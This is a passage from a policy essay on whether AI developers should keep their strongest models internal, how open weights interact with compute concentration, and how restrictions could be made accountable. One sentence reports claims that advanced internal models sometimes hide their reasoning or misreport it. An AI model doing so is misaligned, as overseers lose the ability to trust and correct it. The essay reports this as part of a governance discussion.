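Some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI now favour much tighter restriction. In November 2026, Mills reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen unnamed sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. Some thought the control problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

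An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the idea more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

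Keeping a model inside the company that built it would concentrate its benefits there. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check the proof, but they can't use the model on their own problems. Their position is much like that of the people of Bensalem in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, who learn only what Salomon's House chooses to announce.

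The company can also use the model to build a better one. Suppose it is *g* months ahead of its rivals, and the model makes its research *r* times as fast as theirs. After *t* months its lead is

*g* + (*r* − 1)*t*.

A company that starts four months ahead of its rivals and uses its own model to work 1.5 times as fast as they do would be ten months ahead after a year. If it sold the model to its rivals and they sped up equally, the lead would stay at four months. These figures are invented, and a shortage of chips would limit the gain, but they show how a company could turn a modest lead into a large one without selling anything.

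The public would not necessarily be safer either. Some of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in were unreleased. Thieves can steal the weights of an internal model, and an employee can misuse it. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which is just as serious when the user works for the developer. A law that required tests before release, as Amodei proposed in July, would not cover a model that its developer never released. Staff could use it for months before anyone outside knew it existed.

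Business Today mentions a compromise from the Axios report, in which companies would sell limited products for science, mathematics and business while keeping the full model to themselves. Outsiders would get more of the benefit, but they would still have to trust the company about what the full model can do and how the company uses it.

### Free weights and expensive chips

Opening a model does not spread power evenly either. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Kimi K3's recommended minimum is 64 processors per copy, so a company with 100,000 processors could run about 1,560 copies at once, while a university department with 64 could run one. If the model can do research or find software flaws, the company can do far more of that work with the same free download.

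Publishing model weights may strengthen the companies with the largest data centres, including some that signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Developers that publish their weights also gain. ChinaTalk credits openness with earning trust and users around the world for Chinese developers, much as Barth's guru gains standing by teaching. A government that wants influence abroad can give models away for the same reason.

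But the university department is still better off with one copy than with none, and nobody can withdraw that copy after a dispute. The department can also rent more processors from several competing suppliers. Open release reduces the power of the model's maker more reliably than that of whoever owns the most chips. To limit the chip owner's power, a government would have to look at who controls computing, and it could do that whether models were open or closed.

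### Making guardians answer for their decisions

Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that somebody has to guard dangerous things, and that secrecy has been abused most where the guardians answered to nobody. One remedy is to have outside evaluators examine a model in private and publish their verdict without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break its guardrails, and Anthropic says none of them found a general way through. Yet a single report from one company was enough to get the model shut down. Evaluators can do little to restrain a guardian who is free to ignore them. For internal models, they would also need access during training, well before anyone discusses a release.

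Published criteria let an excluded person argue that the guardian got the decision wrong, but they work less well if they are easy to evade. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could design its next model to stay just under two trillion parameters. The "global leading" test is harder to evade, but it names no ranking body, so officials can choose the ranking that gives the answer they want. A regulator could publish a numerical threshold for starting a review, then give written reasons for its decision. If the reasons were sensitive, a court could examine them in private.

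An expiry date makes the guardian justify a restriction again as circumstances change, but only if the restriction is hard to renew. American secrecy orders on patents now last one year, but agencies can keep renewing them, and more than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. Most classified American documents become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption, but that rule does not apply to nuclear information that is classified from the moment it is created.

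A restriction on an AI model should probably expire much sooner, because open models have been catching up within months. The executive order of June 2026 limited reviews before release to 30 days. That limit did not apply to the order against Fable 5, which was issued under export law after the model's release.
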